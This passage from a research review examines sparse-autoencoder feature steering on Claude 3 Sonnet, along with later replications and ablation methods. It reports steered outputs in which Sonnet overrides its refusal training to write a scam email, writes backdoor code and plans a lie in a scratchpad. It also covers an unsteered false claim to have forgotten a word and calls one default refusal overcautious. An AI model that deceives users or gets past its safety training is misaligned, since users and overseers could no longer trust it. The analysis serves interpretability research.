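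These results show that each direction can produce behaviour related to its label on the prompt shown. The team labelled the features before steering with them, so this is a real finding about a commercial model. The paper prints or describes one steered response for most features. It does not report how many prompts or features the team tried, or how often the same clamp gives the same kind of answer.

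The individual outputs also help settle some of the doubts about the labels. None of the printed examples for the sycophantic praise feature shows a speaker giving up a correct opinion, but Sonnet did so in the steering experiment. By default, it told the user that people had used the saying since at least the 1800s. With the feature raised, it accepted the user's claim to have invented it and predicted that the saying would go down in history. This is much closer to what AI researchers mean by sycophancy, although the same output would result if the feature only made Sonnet praise the user so lavishly that it left out the correction.

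Raising the scam email feature led Sonnet to write an email that it refuses to write by default. Because the feature responds to scam emails and Anthropic had trained Sonnet not to help with fraud, raising it might instead have made a harmless request look more like fraud and led to a firmer refusal. The result shows that raising the feature this much shapes what Sonnet writes and can override its training to refuse. However, the request was ambiguous, since people often have honest reasons to ask for money, and the default refusal looks overcautious. The experiment does not show whether the feature would overcome a refusal of a plainly criminal request.

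The unsafe code example involves a memory mistake in the C programming language. A C program has to reserve memory before copying text, including one extra byte to mark the end of the text. "Hello, World!" has 13 characters, so it needs 14 bytes. By default, Sonnet reserved 14. With the feature at 5×, it reserved 13, so the copy would write past the end of the reserved memory. This is a buffer overflow, a common source of security holes. The steered program also left out a line break after the printed message, which has nothing to do with security. Raising the feature may therefore have caused coding mistakes in general, as well as security flaws. Steering with an unrelated feature at the same strength would help show whether the effect is specific to security, but the team reports no such control.

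The backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, made Sonnet write a program that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it. Sonnet added helpful comments and used variable names such as "socket_backdoor", which a programmer trying to hide a backdoor would not use. The output resembles a textbook example, which fits the appendix label, "Discussion of backdoors in code", better than it fits covert sabotage.

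Other results fit their labels less well. Increasing a feature for awareness of gender bias changed Sonnet's pronouns for a nurse from a mixture to exclusively female. Sonnet then explained that the choice of pronoun reflected a stereotype and that there are many male nurses. The feature seems to bring up the subject of gender and professions without favouring one attitude to it, so increasing it might not reduce bias.

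The hatred experiment used 20×, well above the usual range. Sonnet wrote racist abuse and then called itself a "deplorable bot" that should be removed from the internet. Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". A simpler possibility is that the direction responds both to hateful text and to text that denounces it, since the two often appear together in online arguments. Steering strongly along that direction might then produce both. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

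Lowering the assistant feature to −2× made Sonnet claim to be a person, which the team takes as evidence that the feature helps represent the assistant persona. Some of the persona remained, since the steered Sonnet still said it was "here to help". The feature's example texts are scripts and interviews with named speakers, so lowering it may also have made the prompt look less like a dialogue between a user and a machine.

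The result most relevant to deception came from steering with the secrecy feature. When researchers raised the feature's activity, the reasoning Sonnet wrote in its scratchpad included a plan to lie, which goes somewhat beyond the secrecy common to the feature's example texts. The experiment shows that Sonnet can plan a lie when steered with this feature, but not whether the feature is active when Sonnet misleads someone without steering.

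The team introduces this result by writing that the features in its deception and power-seeking group "really do seem to induce a corresponding behavior", but it describes a steered output for only one of the five, secrecy. The team adds in an appendix that steering with the self-improving AI feature worked, but doesn't show the result. The paper reports no steering results for "Treacherous turns", "Biding time", "Influence / manipulation" or the biological weapons feature. These are among the features whose example texts leave the most doubt about their labels. Raising "Treacherous turns" might make Sonnet cooperate with a user and then betray them, or it might make Sonnet write about dishonest companies. Knowing which it does would help a lot in judging the label.

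### The code error feature

The team has fuller evidence for the code error feature, 1M/1013764, because it tested both what activates the feature and what happens when the feature's value goes up or down. In the team's earlier hand-written tests, the feature responded to mistakes in Python, C and Scheme code but not to a typo in English. In the example texts, it was also active on programs that overflow an array, assert that 1 equals 2, add a string to an integer, or write to an address where no data can be stored.

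The code error feature spans an unusually wide range of programming languages. Sonnet's features for basic Python syntax carried over somewhat to similar languages such as Java, but not to distant ones such as Haskell. The team suspects that more abstract features span more languages, but the code error feature was its only concrete example so far.

Templeton and colleagues point out that this evidence shows only that the feature responds to bugs. They therefore ran three steering experiments on short Python sessions, in which a programmer types code and Python prints the result.

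In the first experiment, the session defined a correct function for adding two numbers and called it with 1 and 2. The right output is 3, but with the feature at 3×, Sonnet wrote an error message falsely stating that Python cannot add an integer to an integer. The message also included an invented file path containing a real person's name, which the team removed before publication. Sonnet produced a correctly formatted error message for code with no fault, as one would expect if the feature represents "this code has an error" in general terms.

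In the second, the function contained the misspelled variable "rihgt". By default, Sonnet correctly predicted that Python would report that the name was not defined. With the feature at −5×, it answered 3, the result the function would have given without the typo.

In the third experiment, the team used the faulty function again but added Python's marker for a new line of input at the end of the prompt. With the feature at −5×, Sonnet rewrote the function with the variable spelled correctly. The team warns that this behaviour is sensitive to details of the prompt, but still takes the result as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and Sonnet's understanding of bugs.

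These three results are more convincing together than any single row of the table above. Raising and lowering the feature have opposite effects, and both fit a label that the team had already tested on inputs chosen to rule out alternatives. But the feature might mean "an error message is about to appear" instead of "this code contains a mistake". Such a feature would also be active on broken code, would cause a false error message when raised, and would suppress a true one when lowered. The rewritten function is evidence against this interpretation, because correcting a variable name involves more than leaving out an error message, but it is the most fragile of the three results.

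Lowering the code error feature left the bug in the code and made Sonnet wrong about what the code would do. A feature with an alarming label may help a model recognise a problem, so a developer who suppresses it could make the model worse at noticing that problem. For example, a model might need a scam feature to warn a user about a scam. Developers have to test each feature to find out whether lowering it removes a bad behaviour or the ability to detect it.

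### The "forget" case

The paper's one case study of deception starts with Sonnet, without any steering, falsely claiming to have "forgotten" a word at the user's request. The word is still available to it, because a transformer has access to the earlier text of the conversation whenever it writes a new token.

The internal conflict feature, 1M/284095, was active immediately before Sonnet's final answer. Its example texts are about people who face hard choices, such as a character in a "terrible quandary". When the team clamped this feature to twice its maximum before the final answer, Sonnet revealed the "forgotten" word and explained that it could not really forget information. Clamping feature 1M/560566, which represents openness and honesty, also led to an accurate answer.

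The internal conflict experiment is the closest the paper comes to a practical use of steering for honesty. One advantage over the other experiments is that it corrects a false claim the model makes in ordinary use, without steering. It also uses a multiple of 2, the smallest positive one among the paper's results, so it moves the activity less far from its normal range than most of the others do.

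It is harder to say that Sonnet was deceiving anyone. A person who hears "forget I mentioned it" normally replies "of course", and nobody takes the reply as a report about their memory. Sonnet's training text must contain many such exchanges, so Sonnet may have given the conventional answer. It also may not have been using any accurate information about its own memory when it answered. The steered explanation shows that Sonnet could state the truth about forgetting, but not that it was representing that truth when it claimed the opposite.

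The role of the internal conflict feature is also ambiguous. It was active just before the false claim, which could mean that Sonnet represented a conflict between pleasing the user and being accurate. But the feature might respond to any awkward request like this one, in which someone reveals something and then wants to take it back, even if Sonnet went on to answer truthfully. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have to compare the feature's activity before false and true answers to similarly awkward requests. The paper reports only this one prompt.

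In most of the other steering experiments, the feature was inactive until the team clamped it. In this case, the team chose the internal conflict feature because it was already active on the prompt, and then strengthened it. The effect is still causal, since the answer changed when the feature changed, but it is less surprising that a feature already active on the prompt can influence the answer.

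Both the honesty feature and the internal conflict feature led to an accurate answer, although their labels describe quite different things. Raising the honesty feature is an obvious way to get an honest answer. Explaining the effect of the internal conflict feature requires assuming that more conflict leads Sonnet to admit the difficulty. Perhaps several directions that make Sonnet more reflective would do the same, and clamping a few unrelated features to the same multiple would have tested this. This method of correcting deception also depends on someone knowing that the answer is false, because the researchers had to notice the problem before they looked for a feature that fixed it.

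### Comparison with directions built from a few examples

Researchers steered models long before they used SAEs to do it. Early work on image-generating networks added and subtracted internal vectors to change a picture. For language models, a common approach is to build a simple probe from texts with and without a concept, as the team did for its case studies, and add the probe's direction while the model writes. If this works as well as an SAE feature, the large and expensive dictionary adds little to steering.

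Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison. They took seven cases in which steering with a feature had succeeded and in which they could find the feature quickly from one or two example texts with the concept and one or two without. In most cases these were the texts they had originally used to find the feature. Where they had used only texts with the concept, they wrote matching ones that lacked it. From the same texts, they computed a direction

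v = average of x⁺ − average of x⁻

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the middle-layer activity on the last token of the texts with and without the concept. They then steered with

x′ = x + α v

and adjusted the strength α by hand. If the output was nonsense, they lowered α, and if nothing changed, they raised it, narrowing the value down to steps of 0.1.

| Result | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Both methods worked about equally well (2 cases) | Gender bias; agreement |
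| Only the feature steered usefully (5 cases) | Secrecy; sycophancy; code errors; self-improving AI; developing methamphetamine |

Features clearly did better than the simpler method, which steers with the difference between examples, but the comparison favoured them. All seven cases were ones where steering with a feature had already worked, so the simpler method could at best match it. A fair comparison would also include any concepts for which the feature failed and the simpler method succeeded. The team judged the outputs by eye, and its search for the right steering strength was thorough but not systematic. It calls the comparison qualitative and says more careful work is necessary, though it felt convinced that it had not missed an interesting result from these particular directions.

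The small number of examples puts the simpler method at a further disadvantage, because the model's activity on two texts differs in many ways unrelated to the concept. If one text is about a spy who hides a document and the other is about a clerk who files it, the difference in activity reflects secrecy, but also spies, clerks and everything else that differs between the texts. With more pairs on different subjects, these accidental differences tend to cancel out.

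An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the concept contributes a vector of length 10 to every pair, and that the unrelated differences in a single pair add up to a vector of length 40 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the measured direction and the concept's true direction is then

10 / √(10² + 40²) ≈ 0.24

Most of the steering vector is irrelevant, and turning up its strength turns up the irrelevant part as well. If the unrelated differences vary independently, averaging over 100 pairs reduces their length by a factor of √100 to about 4, and the similarity rises to

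10 / √(10² + 4²) ≈ 0.93

The SAE has already learned its directions from an enormous amount of text, so a feature does not reflect the incidental details of one pair of sentences. The comparison measures the benefit of learning directions in advance. It does not show whether the SAE's directions are better than those a researcher could build with a proper dataset for one concept. The team acknowledges that researchers in most applications are not limited to a handful of examples, and that methods without features may then be as effective or more so.

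The team ran its steering experiments to establish that features have the causal effects their labels predict. It did not try to find the best way to steer a model, and it left a rigorous comparison of methods to future work.

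## What later steering tests found

Most of the May 2024 demonstrations showed one steered answer per feature. Five months later, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), in which researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics and measured the effects with multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general ability.

### Bias tests on Sonnet itself

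The 29 features came from the same 34M dictionary. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) lists their numbers, two of which match safety-relevant features from the first paper, "Gender bias awareness" and the "yeah, me too" feature. The others respond to subjects such as racism, ageism, disability, abortion, political neutrality and refusal. The list includes no features from the deception and power-seeking group, so the results are only indirect evidence about "Secrecy" or "Biding time".

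The researchers first checked whether steering made the model less capable. They varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge across many subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5, which Anthropic calls the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range. The range was much the same for all 29 features.

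These factors appear to be on the same scale as the multiples in the first paper, because a factor of 5 produced the same kind of answer to the nurse prompt as the paper described at 5×. If so, the Golden Gate Bridge and scam email demonstrations, at 10×, and the hatred experiment, at 20×, used strengths that would probably have lowered Sonnet's test scores. Durmus reports that at a factor of 12, Sonnet talked about recruiting men as elementary school teachers instead of completing the sentence about the nurse.

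Ronge and colleagues object that the sweet spot measures only damage to the model, since steering a feature with almost no influence would also leave test scores intact. The bias results partly answer this objection, because steering some features within the sweet spot did change Sonnet's answers.

The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. A model gets a high bias score if its answers tend to follow stereotypes. On a second set of questions, the researchers also counted how often Sonnet chose answers opposed to abortion or immigration. The table gives the main effects. Anthropic reports the changes as percentages without specifying whether they are percentage points.

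| Feature | Steering factor | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender identity bias | up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Age bias | up 13% |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | 0 to 5 | Age bias | down 17% |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | 0 to 5 | Disability bias | down 7% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers | up 50% |
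| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers | up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers | up 3.9% |

The nurse experiment left open whether raising "Gender bias awareness" would make Sonnet less biased. On BBQ, raising the feature made Sonnet more biased. The researchers suggest that the steered model may dwell too much on gender. They also point out that their labels describe the subject of the texts that activate a feature, but not the direction in which the feature pushes the model.

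The effects on other subjects are harder to interpret. The pro-life feature does not appear to be active on text about immigration, but it changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature about immigrants taking jobs did. The pro-life feature's label may be too narrow, or Sonnet may associate the two opinions, as many people who write about politics do.

The appendix contains some evidence for the second explanation. Durmus describes an experiment in which the researchers instructed Sonnet to hold a particular view on abortion, without steering any features or mentioning immigration. Sonnet chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when given a mildly pro-choice instruction and 51.45% of the time when given a mildly anti-abortion one. So at least some of the spillover probably comes from Sonnet itself and not from a fault in the SAE. It is less obvious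 why a feature for gender bias should affect age bias.

The most encouraging result came from two features, one labeled as neutrality and the other as multiple perspectives. As their labels suggested, increasing either one tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories, though increasing the neutrality feature also lowered accuracy somewhat on the BBQ questions.

Anthropic concludes that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes" in a model's output. The researchers see no inherent reason why a feature's effect on the answer should match the texts that activate it. They also note that they tested only 29 features out of millions, used only multiple-choice questions, and estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which made the results noisy. As in the first paper, they also steered Sonnet while it read the question, so a feature could have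 changed how Sonnet understood it.

### A replication on Llama

Ronge and colleagues tried the first paper's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with 32 public SAEs, one for each layer, each with about 32,000 features. A language model had written the feature labels. According to their appendix, their steering coefficient multiplies the feature's direction, not its highest activation, so a coefficient of 10 is not the same as 10× on Sonnet.

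Later tests reproduced the basic steering results. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee vocabulary in English, German and Japanese. By default the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with this feature at a coefficient of 2 it answered coffee. At −2 it no longer answered coffee when prompted for the Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast. Steering with features for regret, hypothetical phrasing and list-making also had effects that matched their labels.

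Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 18 was labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it was also active on the exposure setting of a camera, and lowering it removed the word "exposure" from a text about photography. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on "coffin". When the researchers lowered it, the model used "casket" instead of "coffin" to finish a sentence about a funeral. A Morocco feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals". In these cases steering revealed the mistake, because the results matched the activations and contradicted the label.

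Telling similar features apart was harder. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. The researchers wrote ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the one about cafés, and measured how strongly each feature responded to each group. The intended feature scored highest for only two of the five groups. Across all layers they found more than 150 features that mention coffee, including three with the same label that were active on different words and steered the model differently. A developer who wanted to suppress a subject could not tell from the labels which feature to choose.

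Whether a feature was active also depended on context in ways that were not clear from its label. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". Another, for coffee's origins and effects, was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which fits its label.

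The effect of steering depended on the layer and the exact strength. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often had little effect. One feature for coffee and health led the model to name coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5 and hot tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin, but never a pigeon, as an example of a bird at three strengths.

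Some of these surprises may be due to chance. The researchers fixed one random seed, which makes each result repeatable but gives only one sampled continuation per setting. When a model chooses words partly at random, even weak steering can change the first word and everything after it, so "soccer" at a coefficient of 1 may not be evidence about the tennis feature. Repeating each prompt 50 times would have separated the feature's effect from chance. The robin result is more convincing because it recurred at every strength they tried.

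### How far Llama can speak for Sonnet

The replication used a smaller model, different labels and dictionaries about a thousand times smaller than Sonnet's largest. A small dictionary has to cover many concepts with few features, so it is more likely to combine hazards and photography in one "exposure" feature, which a larger dictionary might separate. But a larger dictionary also splits subjects more finely, as happened with San Francisco on Sonnet, so choosing among near-duplicate features would probably be harder on Sonnet than on Llama.

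The "coffin" feature comes from layer 29 of 32, close to the output, so it is weak evidence about Sonnet's middle-layer features. The Morocco and exposure features, from layer 18, are more relevant.

Ronge and colleagues present examples rather than a random sample, so their work gives no failure rate. They argue that a few easily found faults are enough to cause concern about a method meant for safety-critical settings. This is a sound argument against relying on any single label, but it does not show that most of Sonnet's labels are wrong. The best reason to think that the problem extends to Sonnet is Anthropic's own finding with "Gender bias awareness", which does not depend on Sonnet resembling other models.

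### Steering with features against simpler methods

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compared steering methods far more broadly than Anthropic's seven cases had, using Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

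score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer scores zero overall if any of the three is zero, as when a steered model constantly mentions coffee but ignores the question.

The next table combines the original AxBench results with those from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which repeated the SAE part of the benchmark.

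| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: instructions to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1: one direction trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA: fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between averages, with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
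| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues, best selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original results, SAE features did worse than difference-in-means, a simpler method that uses the difference between average activations. This supports the suspicion that the simpler method failed on Sonnet partly because researchers used only one or two examples to build it.

Arad and colleagues attribute the low SAE scores to the choice of features. They distinguish input features, whose direction matches the words that activate them, from output features, which make particular words more likely when raised. To find output features, they multiply each feature's direction by the matrix Gemma uses to turn its final activity into word predictions, and list the 20 tokens the direction favours most. They then raise the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether those tokens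 become more likely.

Few features were of both kinds. A feature in layer 8 was strongly active on the word "primary", but raising it either had no visible effect or made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 promoted the word "hair" and produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair, though none of the words that most activated it were among the words it promoted. A person labelling the second feature from its activating texts could easily have missed its effect on the output.

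Keeping only the features with high output scores raised the benchmark result to 0.546 at layer 20. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is correct relative to the original SAE results. Relative to their own unselected features, the gain is 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31, so the rest must come from other differences in how they ran the test. The selection also discards many features, so a developer who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that its feature has been removed.

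The analysis may apply only loosely to Sonnet. In Gemma, features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. Both measures are based on particular words, so they could easily miss a feature for something like flattery, which people can express in many different words.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more accurate labels steer better, as they should if labels are a good guide to effects. They trained 90 SAEs on three small models and ranked them by automated interpretability and by steering score. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved greatly, but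 its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

That result concerns averages over whole SAEs and does not compare individual features with their own labels. Still, it is a reason not to treat an accurate description of the texts that activate a feature as a prediction of what steering with that feature will do.

### A stronger result for labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reached a more favourable conclusion by changing how features are labelled. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts with a high share. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

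They then clamped each feature with the method from the Sonnet paper and tuned its strength separately, using some of the instructions to choose the strength and others to score it. On several forums the features scored about as well as LoRA but below prompting. Randomly chosen features with their machine-written labels from the public site Neuronpedia did about as poorly as in the original benchmark.

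Prompting still scored higher overall, but the concept scores were close, since the steered model brought up the subject almost as reliably as a model instructed to do so. Steering therefore scored lower mainly because the model followed instructions less well or wrote less fluently. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage", useful in research but less useful in a product. They also found that the language model judge sometimes gave no points for a concept that was clearly present, so the absolute scores may be somewhat too low.

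In their most informative check, the researchers dropped the output score and chose labels using only the texts that activate each feature. Performance fell only modestly. For these features, a label that described the input well also predicted the output well, which they call surprising. But they had picked the best matches from a large dictionary, using posts that people had already labelled, and typical features with typical labels did not behave this way.

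Later work has moved further from steering with a single labelled feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better results from adding features that represent similar things. This fits the Sonnet team's guess that one feature has to be unnaturally strong because it must produce the effect of several. According to *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), many recent methods use labelled datasets to find and weight the relevant features. Such combinations make sparse autoencoders more useful for control, but their higher scores are not evidence that any one feature is labelled correctly.

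### What steering proves about a label

Prompting's lead over steering on AxBench matters to developers who want to control a model. It is irrelevant to whether a feature represents a concept, since a crude intervention can still reveal what a direction means, and the doubts about meaning come from other evidence.

Steering a feature far beyond its natural range can activate parts of the model that the feature does not normally affect. Suppose a unit in a later layer receives half of the feature's strength as input and becomes active only when that input exceeds 40. If the feature peaks at 30 in ordinary text, the unit receives at most 15 and stays off. Steering the feature to 5× its maximum raises its strength to 150 and the unit's input to 75, so the unit starts to influence the answer. The experiment would show a real causal effect, but through a route that the feature does not use in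 ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem when it warns that steering may produce internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. It suggests alternatives such as rescaling only features that are already active.

This objection applies less to results within the sweet spot than to those at 10× or 20×, but it still applies. Even a factor of 1 adds the feature at its highest recorded strength to every token, including tokens where nothing in the text would activate it.

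Defenders of steering can point to its effects on prompts where the feature was inactive. Artificially activating the feature might break the model or change its answer, but there is no obvious reason it would produce the subject that the label predicted.

Selective reporting weakens this reply. Suppose a steered answer fits its label by luck one time in 20, and a researcher tries ten combinations of prompt and strength for each feature and publishes the best. Luck would then produce a match for 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of features. Seven matches from seven features would have a probability of about 1 in 600, but seven from 18 would be unremarkable, and Anthropic did not publish its total. Still, chance is not a plausible explanation for results like these. A claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge is far less likely by chance than 1 in 20. Jørgensen and Hansen also scored all the matches that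 their procedure selected, on instructions they had not used to choose the strength, and the themes still appeared.

A themed effect is therefore good evidence that a direction is connected to a subject, both in what activates it and in what it makes the model write, but it is weaker evidence about the model's behaviour. A text about coffee is likely to go on mentioning coffee, so a feature that detects coffee will help to predict more mentions of it. Similarly, a feature that detects stories about deception should make a model write more about deception, but it may not make the model deceive its user. The Stack Exchange experiment doesn't test this, because its tags are subjects rather than kinds of behaviour. A feature's subject can also be very different from its effect on behaviour. Raising "Gender bias awareness", for example, made Sonnet discuss stereotypes about nurses but also made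 its answers on BBQ more stereotyped.

Ronge and colleagues recommend spending less effort on interpreting features and more on testing their effects, much as regulators approve drugs on evidence from patients without knowing every mechanism. This approach suits a developer who wants to change a model's output. A developer who wants to use a deception feature as a warning sign also needs to know what activates it when nobody is steering the model.

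## Whether the model uses these features when nobody intervenes

Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model. Steering can't rule this out, because it activates the feature where the model had not. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, for example, doesn't show whether the bridge feature affects the answer when someone asks an unsteered Sonnet for a good walk in San Francisco.

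### Removing a feature instead of forcing it

Ablation is the more direct test. Researchers run the model on an ordinary prompt, set one feature to zero at one token, and record how much the output changes. With aᵢ for the feature's activation, uᵢ for its direction and x for the activity at that token, the later layers receive

x′ = x − aᵢ uᵢ

This clamps the feature to zero at a single token, so the change is never larger than the activation the model itself produced.

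To measure the change, the team compares two possible next tokens. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Write Δ for the logit of the token of interest minus the logit of a baseline token. Raising Δ by 1 multiplies the odds of the first token against the second by about 2.7. Then

ablation effect = Δ(x) − Δ(x′)

Ablation is slow, because each feature at each token needs its own run. With up to 300 active features per token, a prompt of 20 tokens could take 6,000 runs. Attribution estimates all these effects from a single gradient g, which records how fast Δ changes as each number in x changes:

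attribution = aᵢ × (uᵢ · g)

If Δ were a linear function of x, the two quantities would be equal. The team often used attribution to shortlist features and then ablated those features.

The formula multiplies how active a feature is by how much the output depends on its direction at that moment. Suppose a model has to choose between "sad" and "happy", and three features are active, with invented numbers:

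| Feature | Activation | uᵢ · g | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "alone" | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Punctuation | 12 | −0.05 | −0.6 |
| Sadness | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The sadness feature is the least active of the three but has the largest effect. Removing it would lower Δ by about 2, which would cut the odds of "sad" against "happy" to roughly a seventh of their original value.

The estimate fails where the model's response is nonlinear. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs a feature's strength, capped at 3. If the feature is at 4, a small change doesn't affect the unit, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. But removing the feature takes the unit from 3 to 0, so the ablation effect is large.

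Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses, because other features may carry the same information. If either of two active features is enough to produce the same output, removing one changes nothing. A large ablation effect is good evidence that the model uses a feature on that prompt, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### John's mood and Kobe Bryant's team

Templeton and colleagues worked through two short prompts in detail. In the first, John says that he wants to be alone right now, and Sonnet has to continue "John feels". They compared "sad" with "happy". Whether they ranked features by attribution or by ablation, the same two came out on top:

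- 1M/22623, for a need or desire to be alone, which was active from the word "alone" onwards
- 1M/781220, for sadness, crying and grief, which was active on "John feels"

Nothing in the prompt mentions sadness, so Sonnet had already partly worked out John's mood by the middle layer. The feature for wanting to be alone also had its own effect, which the team takes to mean that later layers further process what John said. Ranking features by average activation was less useful. Several of the most active features responded to the marker at the start of the text. Among the rest, the feature for wanting to be alone again ranked first, but the next two responded to "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone".

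The other prompt asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Sonnet correctly answers Sacramento, and the team used Albany as the baseline because it was the wrong capital Sonnet was most likely to give. Sonnet has to get from Bryant to his team or city, then to the state, then to its capital. The five features with the largest ablation effects, in order, were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five features ranked highest by attribution, in a different order.

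The prompt doesn't mention California or the Lakers. When features were ranked by activation across the prompt, the Lakers feature was 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features.

As a check, Sonnet was also asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The answer should be Boston, and the state is irrelevant. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as one would expect if Sonnet uses the California feature to find the state and not for every question about Bryant.

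The team calls the Bryant question "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With other baseline tokens, the method sometimes found features for trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, the important features only reflected the input or the upcoming output, with no interesting step in between. The researchers suspect that in those cases most of the relevant computation happens in layers before or after the middle one, which this study's dictionaries did not cover.

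### Why a very active feature may do little

For the John prompt and the question about the capital, the team ablated every active feature and compared the results with two measures that take less compute, attribution and activation. The ablation effect had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution and about 0.12 with activation. Attribution therefore accounts for about 66% of the variance in the ablation effect (the square of the correlation), and activation for little more than 1%.

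This seems to conflict with the team's argument that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour, which it used to play down the low specificity of weak ones, but the formula is consistent with both. For one feature in one context, doubling the activation doubles the attribution, but uᵢ · g can differ so much between features that it outweighs the difference in activation. A strong activation of the deception feature probably matters more than a weak one, but it may still matter less than a weak activation of another feature.

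A highly active deception feature may thus contribute almost nothing to what a model writes next. While Sonnet summarises *Othello*, for instance, such a feature could be active throughout, but the next word might depend on features for the characters and the plot. A weakly active feature can also matter. The ten most active features on the Bryant question included none for California, and a search limited to the most active features could miss one for misleading the user in the same way.

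With only two prompts, both ending in a single word that is easy to score, 0.12 may not be typical. Still, the result weakens some of the paper's safety evidence, because the team picked out the features for internal conflict, robots, ghosts and dangerous AI by their activation, which was the weakest indicator of whether the model used a feature.

### The refusal feature

The team found one safety-relevant feature by attribution. They asked Sonnet how to synthesise methamphetamine, let the answer begin with "I", and ranked the features by how much they pushed Sonnet towards "cannot" as the next word. The highest-ranked feature was a general one for harm, which is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

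The team found the feature's examples too unpleasant to publish, and did not publish its number either. Its description resembles that of 1M/954062, which the appendix lists under power-seeking and describes as mentions of harm and abuse, including drugs and credit card theft. If they are the same feature, the power-seeking grouping is misleading, because on this prompt the feature helps Sonnet refuse.

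This is better evidence of ordinary use than a steered answer would be, because nobody set the feature's value. But it comes from one prompt, and it is an attribution score with no reported ablation, so we don't know whether Sonnet would have answered without the feature. The team also didn't report the feature's effect on a harmless question about drugs, such as how doctors treat addiction, where it might be just as active without leading to a refusal.

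The researchers ran no such test on the deception and power-seeking features. Sonnet's false claim to have forgotten a word would have been a good case for one. They could have computed attributions for the false answer against a true one, and ablated the internal conflict feature to see whether the answer changed. They reported the effect of raising the feature's activation but not of ablating it.

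A feature's effect is harder to measure on a lie than on the name of a capital city, because a misleading answer may depend on choices spread over many words, and the team used ablation to measure the effect on only one. The researchers think a satisfactory analysis would probably have to explain the circuits that safety-relevant features belong to, meaning the computations that connect them to the input and the output. A dictionary for a single layer covers only one step of those computations.

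### Directions defined by their effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a later Anthropic paper, tested on a larger scale whether a model uses its internal representations. It mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, and most of its experiments used directions derived from the model's output instead of SAE features.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, extends the idea behind attribution. Attribution asks how a small change in activity would affect the next word on one prompt. The lens averages that dependence over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in the text. For each layer,

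J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

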